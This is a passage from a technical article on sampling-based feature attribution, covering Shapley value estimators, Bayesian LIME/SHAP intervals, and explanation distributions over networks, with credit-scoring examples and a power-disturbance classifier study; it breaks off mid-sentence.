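*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) presents Leverage SHAP, which changes how KernelSHAP samples subsets. Ordinary KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets. With 50 features, it draws subsets of size 1 about 13 times as often as subsets of size 25. Leverage SHAP samples subsets in proportion to their leverage, which measures how strongly a subset's output can influence the fitted regression. In this regression, leverage depends only on the subset's size, and sampling in proportion to it makes every size equally likely. Leverage SHAP adjusts the regression weights to compensate for the changed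 sampling.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the additive fit with a more flexible one. The method fits a simpler function *g* to the sampled outputs and computes the Shapley values of *g* exactly, which is fast if *g* is a set of decision trees. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder, *v* − *g*, by sampling. Adding the two sets of values gives an estimate for *v*, because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' Shapley values.

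Suppose *g* matches the four-factor model except that its joint penalty is 3.6 instead of 4. The Shapley value for utilisation in *g* is 1.8. In the remainder (the model minus *g*), utilisation's step is either 0 or 0.4, so the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.2, and 16 random orders give the half-width that previously took 1,540. Witter and colleagues sample subsets instead of orders, but their method saves samples for the same reason. To avoid bias, they fit *g* on some of the subsets and correct it with others.

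The comparison used eight datasets, with a budget of 40 values of *v* per feature. The figures are squared errors relative to the size of the true values, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Average relative squared error | Ratio to tree-based adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 11 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 6.5 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 3.4 |
| Regression adjustment with trees | 0.00014 | 1 |

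Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so an 11-fold reduction is equivalent to using about 11 times as many random orders. The gains varied a lot. On the Adult census data, the tree-based version had about 1/90 of the squared error of Kernel SHAP, while on a real-estate dataset Leverage SHAP was the most accurate. For datasets with 30 or more features, the models explained were random forests, which suit a tree-based *g* particularly well. With small budgets, the trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP did better.

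Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that all these subset-based methods have the same kind of leading error:

$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\rho_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl(v(S) - g(S)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *q(S)* is the probability of drawing the subset *S*, ρ*ᵢ(S)* is the weight of its output in the Shapley formula, and *g* is the approximation that the method uses, explicitly or implicitly. For KernelSHAP, *g* is the additive fit. Improving *g* or drawing subsets more often where *g* fits badly can therefore reduce the error without more samples.

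Their own method, EASE, does both. It uses 20 per cent of the budget for a pilot sample to locate the misfit, and the rest for a sample designed to minimise this variance. On six real-world tasks, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range of budgets. The gains were clearest for image patches and for measuring the value of training data, and smaller on the three tabular feature-attribution tasks, where an additive *g* apparently already captured most of the model's behaviour. Credit data are also tabular, so a lender might see similarly modest gains.

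*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses the subsets one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every subset and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then picks the subset whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together. On 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features or other players and at most 512 outputs, ShaplEIG nearly always matched or beat the established estimators, often by a wide margin.

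Refitting the Gaussian process between outputs took up to 2 minutes per step for tasks with up to 16 players, and up to 25 minutes for the largest. This delay is worthwhile if each value of *v* requires retraining a model, as when measuring the value of training data. A small credit-scoring network can score many rows in two minutes, so paired sampling with a larger budget makes more sense there.

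### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

LIME makes one model call for each perturbed copy of the input, or perturbation. It usually switches each feature on with probability one half. The standard procedure returns coefficients without a measure of their sampling error.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, add one by treating the fit as a Bayesian regression. They call the result BayesLIME when it uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP when it uses KernelSHAP's. For a perturbation *z* with weight π*ₓ(z)*, they assume

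$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\tau^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right), \quad \phi \mid \tau^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I), \quad \tau^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \tau_0^2)$$

The model being explained is not random, so ε stands for the misfit of the linear function, which may be larger for distant perturbations. The last two terms are priors, the distributions assumed before seeing any outputs. Slack and colleagues set *n*₀ and τ₀² to 10⁻⁶ so that the prior on τ² has almost no influence. After *M* perturbations, the coefficients have the distribution

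$$\phi \mid \tau^2, \text{data} \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi, \tau^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W y$$

Here *Z* has one perturbation per row, *W* is the diagonal matrix of weights, and *y* is the vector of outputs. The centre, φ̂, is the same as the estimate from the regularised form of LIME or KernelSHAP that Slack and colleagues use, so the Bayesian version adds an interval without changing the estimate. To get a 95 per cent credible interval, one repeatedly draws τ² from its updated distribution and then φ given that τ², and keeps the middle 95 per cent of the φ values for each feature.

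Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and checking how often they contained the coefficients computed from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and images from two collections, coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 per cent for BayesLIME and from 87.9 to 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP. On German credit data, coverage was 96.9 per cent for BayesLIME and 89.6 per cent for BayesSHAP, so the BayesSHAP intervals missed about one time in ten instead of the intended one in twenty. The test measures only sampling error, because the 10,000-perturbation benchmark uses the same weights and linear form as the intervals.

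#### How many perturbations

The same model gives an estimate of how many more perturbations are needed. After an initial *M*₀ perturbations, the additional number for a 95 per cent interval of half-width *h* is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(h/1.96)^2} - M_0$$

where *s*² is the weighted average squared misfit and π̄ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues describe the target as the interval's width, but their derivation sets it equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the half-width. Someone who wants a full width of 0.1 should therefore use *h* = 0.05, which quadruples the total.

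With a very wide kernel, all the weights in the four-factor example are 1, and the best linear fit (with an intercept) is off by 1 on every output. So *s*² and π̄ are both 1, and a half-width of 0.1 requires about 1,540 perturbations in total. This count matches the standard error of 2/√*M* in the earlier table.

The formula is less reliable for narrow kernels because it assumes that each feature is on in half of the weighted perturbations. At a kernel width of 0.5, most of the weight goes to perturbations with nearly every feature on. The formula then gives a total of 8 perturbations, while the actual sampling variance of the fit implies about 55. Rechecking the intervals after the extra perturbations guards against stopping too soon.

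On images of the digit 4, Slack and colleagues started with 200 perturbations and found that the observed interval widths closely matched the planned ones. The number of further perturbations varied between images, from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. Using the same default number for every input would therefore waste model calls on some inputs and give imprecise explanations for others.

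#### Focused sampling

Focused sampling is designed to reach a given precision with fewer model calls. After an initial fit, it generates a pool of candidate perturbations and computes how uncertain the linear function's prediction is for each one. It then draws a batch, favouring the most uncertain candidates, queries the model on them and refits. On pictures of French bulldogs, BayesLIME's measure of fit settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling.

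Rundel and colleagues, however, found that when estimating Shapley values, picking the most uncertain subset at each step often gave worse estimates than picking subsets at random. They used a Gaussian process instead of a linear fit and measured error against the true Shapley values, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other. An uncertain output may have little effect on the attributions, and ShaplEIG accounts for this by targeting the Shapley values themselves.

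Focused sampling could also shift the estimand. If the model isn't linear, the best linear fit depends on which perturbations are sampled, and the published procedure doesn't reweight the sample to correct for oversampling uncertain ones. Slack and colleagues checked and found no sign that the method converged to a different explanation, but this doesn't rule out a shift for other models.

### BayLIME and informative priors

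*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose explanations had to be ready within 20 seconds, which allowed only about 100 perturbations. Three runs of LIME on the same picture of a dog gave noticeably different explanations. BayLIME supplements the perturbations with prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs, the results of other explanation methods, or findings from testing the model.

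For a single feature with constant weights *w* and standardised perturbations, BayLIME's estimate is

$$\hat\phi_{\text{BayLIME}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w M}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w M}{\lambda + \alpha w M}\,\hat\phi_{\text{LIME}}$$

where μ₀ is the value expected in advance, λ is the confidence in it, and α is the precision of the new outputs. The confidence λ acts like a number of earlier observations. Users can supply μ₀ and λ themselves, and α as well if they know it. Without prior knowledge, BayLIME sets μ₀ to zero and estimates the other two from the data.

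The prior doesn't depend on the random perturbations or the kernel width, so giving it more weight makes the result less sensitive to both, but can also bias it. In the four-factor example with a very wide kernel, 100 perturbations give an estimate for utilisation centred on 2 with a standard error of 0.2. Suppose the lender's earlier explanations give a prior value of 3, with the same weight as the 100 new perturbations. Repeated runs then vary half as much, but they centre on 2.5, the same value as inquiries. With 900 perturbations and the same prior, the centre moves back to 2.1.

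Zhao and colleagues report better consistency and fidelity than LIME, and a good prior can improve both. But agreement between runs can't reveal a bad prior, since all the runs share it. If a lender's past explanations mostly named utilisation, a prior based on them would pull a new applicant's explanation towards utilisation even if their record was unusual. When model calls are limited, comparing the result with a run that uses no informative prior would at least show how much the prior affects it.

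### What the intervals leave out

An interval based on random orders leaves out the error from the background sample if every order uses the same rows. In the earlier population, where one row in five has a short history, utilisation's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.8 across rows, so a sample of 100 rows adds a standard error of 0.08. If each pair of orders uses a newly drawn row, the recorded values also vary with the rows, so the interval includes this error. About 250 such pairs give an interval with a half-width of 0.1 that covers both sources of error.

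The interval doesn't account for the choice of reference either. Utilisation's attribution is 2 when the reference is the approved applicant and 2.4 when it is that population. Both values are equally correct, but a narrow interval around 2 excludes 2.4.

For LIME, the interval also leaves out the misfit of the linear function. Slack and colleagues show that as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, while the error term converges to the remaining misfit. In the four-factor example, the wide-kernel fit would still miss every output by 1 after a million perturbations, but its interval for utilisation would be a narrow band around 2, or around 3.93 at a kernel width of 0.5. Slack and colleagues therefore report the error term separately as an indicator of quality, and users should read it alongside the interval.

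All these calculations also treat the trained model as fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation from retraining. Including it requires sampling models as well, for instance by drawing a network's weights from a posterior distribution.

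## Sampling attributions from a distribution over models

### Why equally accurate networks disagree

Retraining can change the attributions because many different networks fit the same training data. In the four-factor credit example, suppose every past borrower with high utilisation also had a short history, and vice versa. The data then show that the two together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but not which of them is responsible. One network might add the 4 whenever utilisation is high, another whenever the history is short, and a third only when both are true. All three make identical predictions for every past borrower, but their Shapley values for utilisation and history are 4 and 0 in the first network, 0 and 4 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third.

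*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves a general version of this for gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input feature and which many attribution methods use. For any two-class classifier, one can construct another that gives every input the same label as the first but has completely different gradients almost everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

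*Agree to Disagree* (2021) trained the same network design with different random seeds, data orders and dropout rates, and found that the resulting networks relied on substantially different features. Gradient-based and perturbation-based explanation methods both showed this, so the paper attributes the differences to the networks and not to the explanation methods. It is often impossible to choose between such networks by accuracy. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), 200 training runs of a French language model on the same 8,000 texts produced 100 models with no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

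### From a posterior to an explanation distribution

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior distribution describes which weights θ remain plausible after seeing the training data *D*:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a network with weights θ fits the data, and the second is the prior over the weights. For a given applicant, each θ gives one set of attributions *R*(θ). The posterior over weights therefore produces a distribution over attributions, the explanation distribution. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, introduced this approach for neural networks. The procedure has four steps:

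1. Obtain an approximate posterior *q*, because the exact one is out of reach for most networks.
2. Draw *S* sets of weights from *q*.
3. Compute the attributions for each draw, using the same input, output, reference and features every time.
4. Summarise the *S* attributions of each feature.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate the error of this procedure into two parts. For a feature whose attribution always lies in a range of length *C*, the average over the draws satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

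$$\bigl|\bar R_i - \mathbb{E}_p[R_i]\bigr| \le W_1(P,Q) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the explanation distributions under the exact and approximate posteriors, and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them. With *C* = 1 and 100 draws, the second term is 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence, and increasing the draws to 400 halves it. More draws do not change the first term, which depends on the quality of the approximate posterior.

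### Three ways to draw networks

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, so each random pattern of missing units acts as a different network. The pattern has to stay the same throughout one attribution. Otherwise, the outputs before and after switching utilisation would come from two different networks.

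A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately from different random seeds. It has no explicit posterior, and each trained network counts as one draw. Every draw is a network that someone could have deployed, and separate training runs may produce quite different solutions. But each extra draw requires a full training run, so ensembles are usually small.

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network with weights θ̂ and places a normal distribution around them:

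$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = G + \lambda I$$

*G* measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move away from θ̂, and λ is the precision of the prior. The draws stay close to θ̂ in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there. The prior determines the spread in directions where the loss is flat.

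The full-network version varies every weight. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, applied it to a network with 164,464 weights. A complete covariance matrix would have about 27 billion entries, so they kept only the diagonal of *G*, which treats the weights as independent. They also replaced the network's response to a change in weights with a linear approximation. The last-layer version varies only the 2,064 weights of the final layer, few enough to keep all their correlations. Every draw shares the earlier layers, so they process each input only once, but the last-layer version can't represent networks that have learned different features in those layers.

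Chen, Yu and Muttaqi timed the methods on eight processor cores. Each explanation in the table requires 74 model outputs per draw.

| Method | What it needs | One-off cost after training | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribution map | The deployed network | None | 0.125 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 draws | A network trained with dropout | None | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | Extra training runs | Four further networks | 0.585 |
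| Full-network Laplace, 100 draws | Trained weights and training data | 63 minutes | 27.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace, 100 draws | Trained weights and training data | 25 seconds to 6.4 minutes | 0.11 |

The one-off Laplace times exclude the search for λ. Last-layer Laplace is as fast as a single map here, and increasing the number of draws from 5 to 100 hardly changed its running time.

### Summaries of the draws

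The simplest summaries are the mean and variance of each feature's attributions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) combines them into the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio becomes very large when a feature's mean is close to zero, even if the feature hardly matters in any draw. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) treats a high standard deviation as a sign of a poor explanation. A high standard deviation can also mean that the networks use different features, in which case each attribution may be correct for its own network.

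A percentile map gives each feature's attribution at a chosen percentile of its draws. With *S* draws sorted from lowest to highest, the α-th percentile is

$$R_i^{(\alpha)} = R_{i,(\lceil \alpha S/100\rceil)}$$

so with 100 draws the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest value. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) name three strategies: the intersection (5th percentile), the average, and the union (95th percentile).

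A high attribution at the 5th percentile means that about 95 per cent of the draws give the feature at least that much. If the attribution is high only at the 95th percentile, a small share of the draws, perhaps one in twenty, give the feature that much. In the 2020 paper, Bykov and colleagues explained why a network had classified a photograph as a castle. The ordinary explanation gave positive attributions to both the castle and a lamppost, but at the 5th percentile only the castle's attributions were still positive.

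Draws can agree on a feature that is not a sensible basis for a prediction. Bykov and colleagues also studied a network that had learned to recognise horses partly from a watermark that often appeared in horse photographs. The watermark had a high attribution even at the 5th percentile, which showed that the network relied on it systematically.

These readings apply to positive attributions. A feature that lowers an applicant's risk has a negative attribution, and if the models broadly agree, its 95th percentile is still well below zero.

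Bykov and colleagues tested the strategies on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, with 100 draws per image. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the digit and how well the attributions separated the digit's pixels from the background (AUC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Summary | Share on digit, ensemble | AUC, ensemble | Share on digit, Laplace | AUC, Laplace |
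|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (5th) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Union (95th) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With the ensemble, the intersection put almost all its positive attribution on the digit but missed much of the digit, while the union covered more of the digit but extended into the background. With the Laplace approximation, the intersection put a smaller share of its positive attribution on the digit than the average did, so a low percentile isn't always more precise.

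For an attribution method that is linear in the model's output, the average of the attributions equals the attribution of the average output, a useful property that the percentiles lack. Bykov and colleagues prove the equality for several gradient-based methods, and it also holds for Shapley values. If a lender scores applicants by the average log-odds of five networks, the average of the five sets of Shapley values explains that score exactly. In *A Unified Framework*, Chen and colleagues point out that the property generally fails for nonlinear methods, and they count LIME among these.

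### A credit example

Suppose the networks agree that utilisation and history matter only together, but differ on the size of the joint penalty. The penalty's posterior is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Utilisation gets half the penalty, so its attribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The attribution for inquiries has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations below its mean.

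| Factor | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 1.18 | 2 | 2.82 |
| Short history | 1.18 | 2 | 2.82 |
| Inquiries | 2.01 | 2.5 | 2.99 |

The mean attribution for inquiries exceeds that for utilisation by 0.5, and the gap widens to 0.83 at the 5th percentile because the attribution for inquiries varies less across the networks. But if the two attributions vary independently, utilisation outranks inquiries in about 20 per cent of the draws. The percentiles of separate features don't show how often their order changes, so someone choosing which features to report should also rank the features within each draw and count how often each order occurs.

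The example assumes exact Shapley values for every network. If the explainer also samples, the variance of an attribution has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \theta]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R_i \mid \theta)\bigr]$$

The variance in the sampled attributions comes partly from differences between networks and partly from the explainer's random draws. For utilisation, the variance between networks is 0.25, and using ten random orders per network adds 0.425. Most of the apparent disagreement between networks would therefore be sampling error, which would also lower the 5th percentile. In this example, pairing one order with its reverse removes the explainer's variance entirely. For models with more complicated interactions, the analyst can estimate the two sources of variance separately by running the explainer twice on each network.

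### How much a percentile band covers

Suppose we have *S* independent draws of one feature's attribution, with no ties. They divide the number line into *S* + 1 intervals, and a further draw is equally likely to land in any of them. The probability that it falls between the *k*-th and *ℓ*-th lowest values is therefore

$$\Pr\bigl(R_{i,(k)} \le R_i^{\text{new}} \le R_{i,(\ell)}\bigr) = \frac{\ell-k}{S+1}$$

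With 100 draws, the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains a further draw with probability 90/101, or 89 per cent. This calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. With a five-network ensemble, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the lowest and highest values, and the band contains a sixth network's attribution with probability 4/6, or 67 per cent.

In *A Unified Framework*, Chen and colleagues tested the rule by holding back some draws. A band built from four ensemble members should contain the fifth member's attribution 60 per cent of the time, and it did so 60.1 per cent of the time. Dropout bands also matched their expected coverage, while Laplace bands covered 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points less than expected.

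The coverage applies to one feature at a time. If ten features varied independently, a new draw would fall within all ten 89 per cent bands only 32 per cent of the time. The coverage also applies only to further draws from the same approximate posterior. If that posterior is too narrow, the bands will be too, and this check won't reveal the problem.

### The power-disturbance study

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested percentile maps on a network that classifies disturbances in the electricity supply. Its input is a ten-cycle voltage recording, measured at 640 points. It distinguishes 15 kinds of disturbance, including sags and swells (temporary falls and rises in voltage), interruptions, brief spikes, and combinations such as flicker with a sag. The researchers generated the recordings artificially, so they knew exactly where each disturbance was. They used 11,800 recordings for training, 1,200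 for validation and 3,000 (200 from each class) for testing. The network's accuracy was 99.4 per cent.

The attribution method was occlusion, which sets one cycle of the recording (64 points) to zero, measures the fall in the probability of the chosen class, and repeats this at 73 overlapping positions. Each point's attribution is the average fall over the windows that contain it. For every posterior draw, the researchers took absolute values and rescaled the map so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. They computed the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles over 100 draws.

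They scored the maps on mass accuracy and overlap. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that lies inside the disturbance. To measure overlap, they selected as many of the highest-ranked points as the disturbance contained, then divided the number of points in both sets by the number in either. The table shows the scores for the single map from the deployed network and for two percentiles from full-network Laplace.

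| Disturbance | Mass: single map | Mass: 5th | Mass: 95th | Overlap: single map | Overlap: 5th | Overlap: 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swell | 0.437 | 0.627 | 0.363 | 0.748 | 0.603 | 0.675 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.617 | 0.729 | 0.180 | 0.703 | 0.606 | 0.615 |
| Sag | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Interruption | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.117 | 0.150 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.235 | 0.013 | 0.202 |
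| All 15 classes | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.677 | 0.643 | 0.660 |

The 5th percentile concentrated more attribution inside swells and oscillatory transients, but its highest-ranked points overlapped less with them. For interruptions, the 95th percentile had the higher mass accuracy. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that results for interruptions may be weak because the reference sets the voltage to zero, which changes little when it is already near zero. For notches and spikes, which are much shorter than the occlusion window, both scores were below 0.05 at every percentile. In eight classes the disturbance filled nearly the whole recording, so almost any map scored close to 1. No percentile was best for all classes, and the study didn't test a rule for choosing one on separate data.

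#### Comparison with other methods

At the 5th percentile, the five-network ensemble raised mass accuracy by 0.026 over the deployed network's single map, with no significant change in overlap. Full-network Laplace raised mass accuracy by 0.015 but lowered overlap by 0.034, while the last-layer versions raised mass accuracy by 0.008 to 0.009 and lowered overlap by about 0.02. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest mass accuracy, 0.683, but its network already scored 0.670 with dropout switched off. Most of its advantage over the deployed network's 0.641 therefore came from using a different network rather than from averaging over uncertainty.

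Averaging had a clearer benefit in an earlier experiment in *A Unified Framework*. With a smaller network and noisy recordings, the mean map of a five-network ensemble raised the overlap for the seven hardest classes from 0.257 to 0.299. In the later study, the ensemble's mean map scored 0.676 over all classes, against 0.677 for the single map. The benefit may depend on the network and the data.

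The comparison with LIME and KernelSHAP used 150 recordings and 128 perturbations for each method. LIME returned a map of zeros for 86 recordings, so its scores cover only the other 64. On those, its mass accuracy was 0.816, which was not significantly different from the single occlusion map's 0.770. KernelSHAP had an overlap of 0.601, against 0.666 for the single map. It had to score 40 groups of points from 128 perturbations, so more perturbations might have helped.

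Chen, Yu and Muttaqi also checked the maps against the deployed network's behaviour. They deleted blocks of the recording, highest attribution first, and averaged the predicted probability as blocks were removed. A lower average is better, because deleting the most important parts first should make the probability fall quickly. The single map scored 0.309, the full-network 5th percentile 0.327 and KernelSHAP 0.423. None of the posterior summaries was significantly better than the single map in this test or in two related ones.

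#### The spread of the attributions

On clean recordings, the full-network band from the 5th to the 95th percentile had an average width of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The draws therefore gave different attributions for most points, even though their combined prediction was more than 99 per cent accurate. Adding strong noise cut the deployed network's accuracy to 15 per cent but widened the band only to 0.93.

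A wide band was also a poor sign that an input was unlike the training data. In a comparison of the artificial test recordings with 104 windows of real measurements from the University of Cádiz, a random real window had a wider band than a random artificial one 54 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, was higher for the real window 94 per cent of the time.

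### How the summaries can mislead

#### Percentiles that match no network

A percentile map computes each feature's percentile separately, so its values can come from different draws and the complete map may not match any network. Suppose half the draws attribute 4 to utilisation alone and the other half attribute 4 to history alone. The 5th-percentile map gives both features 0 and the 95th-percentile map gives both 4, so the pair's total is 0 in one map and 8 in the other, although it is 4 in every draw. Grouping the two features before computing the percentiles gives 4 in both maps.

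The mean map gives each factor 2, which also matches no draw and hides the two opposing groups. Clustering the draws and reporting each cluster's average and share of the draws can reveal such groups. Bykov and colleagues found seven clusters of explanations for an image of trousers. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi took 500 maps for one oscillatory transient, all from networks that classified it correctly, and divided them into five clusters. The attribution moved gradually away from the disturbance across the clusters. Their algorithm, k-means, always returns the number of clusters requested, so the five clusters may not represent five distinct strategies.

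#### Rescaling each draw

Suppose one network gives three features the attributions 4, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Rescaling each draw to run from 0 to 1 turns both into 1, 0.5 and 0, which hides the tenfold difference in size. Taking absolute values also hides disagreement about whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Bykov and colleagues instead divide the positive attributions from all draws by one common maximum, which preserves their relative sizes. Credit attributions in log-odds already share a scale, so they don't need rescaling.

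#### A poor posterior

The width of a Laplace posterior depends heavily on how the analyst sets it. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi chose λ in two ways for last-layer Laplace with full covariance. Balancing accuracy on validation data against uncertainty on random noise gave λ = 3.73, while maximising an estimate of how probable the training data were under the model gave λ = 1.18. Moving from the first value to the second raised the average entropy of the predictions from 0.41 to 1.47. The 5th-percentile map had slightly better mass accuracy than the single map at the first value, but worse at the second. In the smaller network of *A Unified Framework*, the unadjusted posterior was far too wide, and Chen and colleagues multiplied the curvature by 17.5 billion to match the predicted confidence to validation data.

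A Laplace posterior can also be too narrow because it covers only the area around one trained network. If that network relies on utilisation, the draws may never include an equally accurate one that relies on history. A deep ensemble is more likely to include both, but five networks could still miss one. If utilisation and history always occur together in the data, more data of the same kind won't show which one matters, so the split between them will depend on the prior or the training procedure.

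### The deployed network or a family of networks

An exact attribution for a network with fixed weights has no uncertainty. If the network that refused an applicant adds 4 for utilisation alone, utilisation's Shapley value is 4, whatever other networks would have done. A 5th percentile of 0 means that some plausible networks don't use utilisation. A lender that relied on that percentile to tell the applicant that utilisation played no part would be describing the wrong network. The band from the 5th to the 95th percentile is not a confidence interval for the deployed network's attribution and may not contain that attribution.

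The family of models is the right subject when a developer wants to know whether the data support a reliance on utilisation, or whether that reliance would persist after retraining. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) takes this approach further than the intersection map. It considers all models that perform above a chosen threshold, and reports a feature's direction or relative importance only if it is the same in all of them. If the order of importance of two features differs between any two models, it leaves the pair unranked, as it would with utilisation and history in the example.

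If the deployed model is an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, the mean of the members' Shapley values correctly explains it. If a single network makes the decision, the lender can compute that network's attributions directly and use the posterior draws to show how much those attributions depend on the choice of network.

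## Deciding which features to report

Sampling can give a lender hundreds of attributions for each feature, but a refused applicant needs a short list of reasons. Two lenders with identical draws can produce different lists if they use different rules to choose which features to report. In the posterior example, the mean attribution is 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for utilisation and short history.

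### Rules for cutting the list

A cut-off of 1.5 on the mean keeps utilisation, history and inquiries. The same cut-off on the 5th percentile keeps only inquiries, at 2.01, because the other two are at 1.18. The table lists three more rules.

| Rule | Claim it supports | Kept in the example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 1.5 | The average attribution across the networks is at least 1.5 | All three | Keeps a factor that many networks barely use |
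| 5th percentile of at least 1.5 | About 95 per cent of the networks attribute at least 1.5 to the factor | Inquiries | Drops an important factor whose attribution varies |
| Positive in at least 95 per cent of draws | The networks agree that the factor raised the risk | All three | Keeps factors with trivial effects |
| Largest factors that reach 80 per cent of the total | The listed factors account for most of the gap in output | All three | Negative attributions distort the total |
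| Top two by mean | No omitted factor has a higher mean attribution | Inquiries and either of the others | Picks the wrong factor when two are close |

The sign rule is a 5th-percentile rule with a cut-off of zero. Utilisation's attribution is above zero in almost every draw and above 1.5 in 84 per cent of them, so a lender that required only 80 per cent of draws to exceed 1.5 would keep the feature.

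The percentile rule fails when features can substitute for one another. If half the networks use only utilisation and the other half use only history, the rule drops both features, although every network relies on one of them. The rule is also unreliable with few draws. With five networks, the 5th percentile is the lowest value, and utilisation exceeds 1.5 in all five with probability 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so the rule would often report utilisation when it should drop it.

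The right percentile depends on whether it is worse to miss a relevant feature or to report an irrelevant one. Bykov and colleagues measured how well attributions picked out cancer cells in microscope images of lung tissue. The AUC rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th. They suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the worse error, and low percentiles for finding the areas most likely to be cancer. A lender could use a low percentile for a similar reason, to avoid naming a reason that played little part in its decision.

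A share of the total is easy to explain to an applicant, but only if all the attributions have the same sign. In the original four-factor example, delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5) make up 58 per cent of the total of 9.5. Suppose the applicant also has a long record with the bank, which lowers the log-odds by 4. The total falls to 5.5, so delinquency and inquiries make up 100 per cent of it, even though utilisation and history still contribute 2 each. Dividing by the sum of the positive attributions avoids this problem.

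### The gap between neighbouring features

A top-k list is correct if the sampling error doesn't push a feature across the boundary between places *k* and *k* + 1. In the four-factor example, the correct top two are delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the lender draws *M* independent random orders, and let *X* be the number in which history comes before utilisation. Utilisation gets the whole joint penalty of 4 in those orders, so its estimate is 4*X*/*M* and history's is 4 − 4*X*/*M*. The estimates for delinquency and inquiries are always 3 and 2.5.

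The list is wrong if utilisation or history comes out above 2.5, which happens when *X* is more than 0.625*M* or less than 0.375*M*. Each order is equally likely to put history or utilisation first, so *X* has a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 10 orders, the list is wrong if *X* is at most 3 or at least 7:

$$P_{10} = \frac{2}{2^{10}}\left[\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{3}\right] = \frac{352}{1024} \approx 0.34$$

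With 100 orders, *X* must be at most 37 or at least 63:

$$P_{100} = \frac{2}{2^{100}}\sum_{x=0}^{37}\binom{100}{x} \approx 0.012$$

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, show what determines the error in general. For a large *M*, the chance that features *i* and *j* come out in the wrong order is approximately

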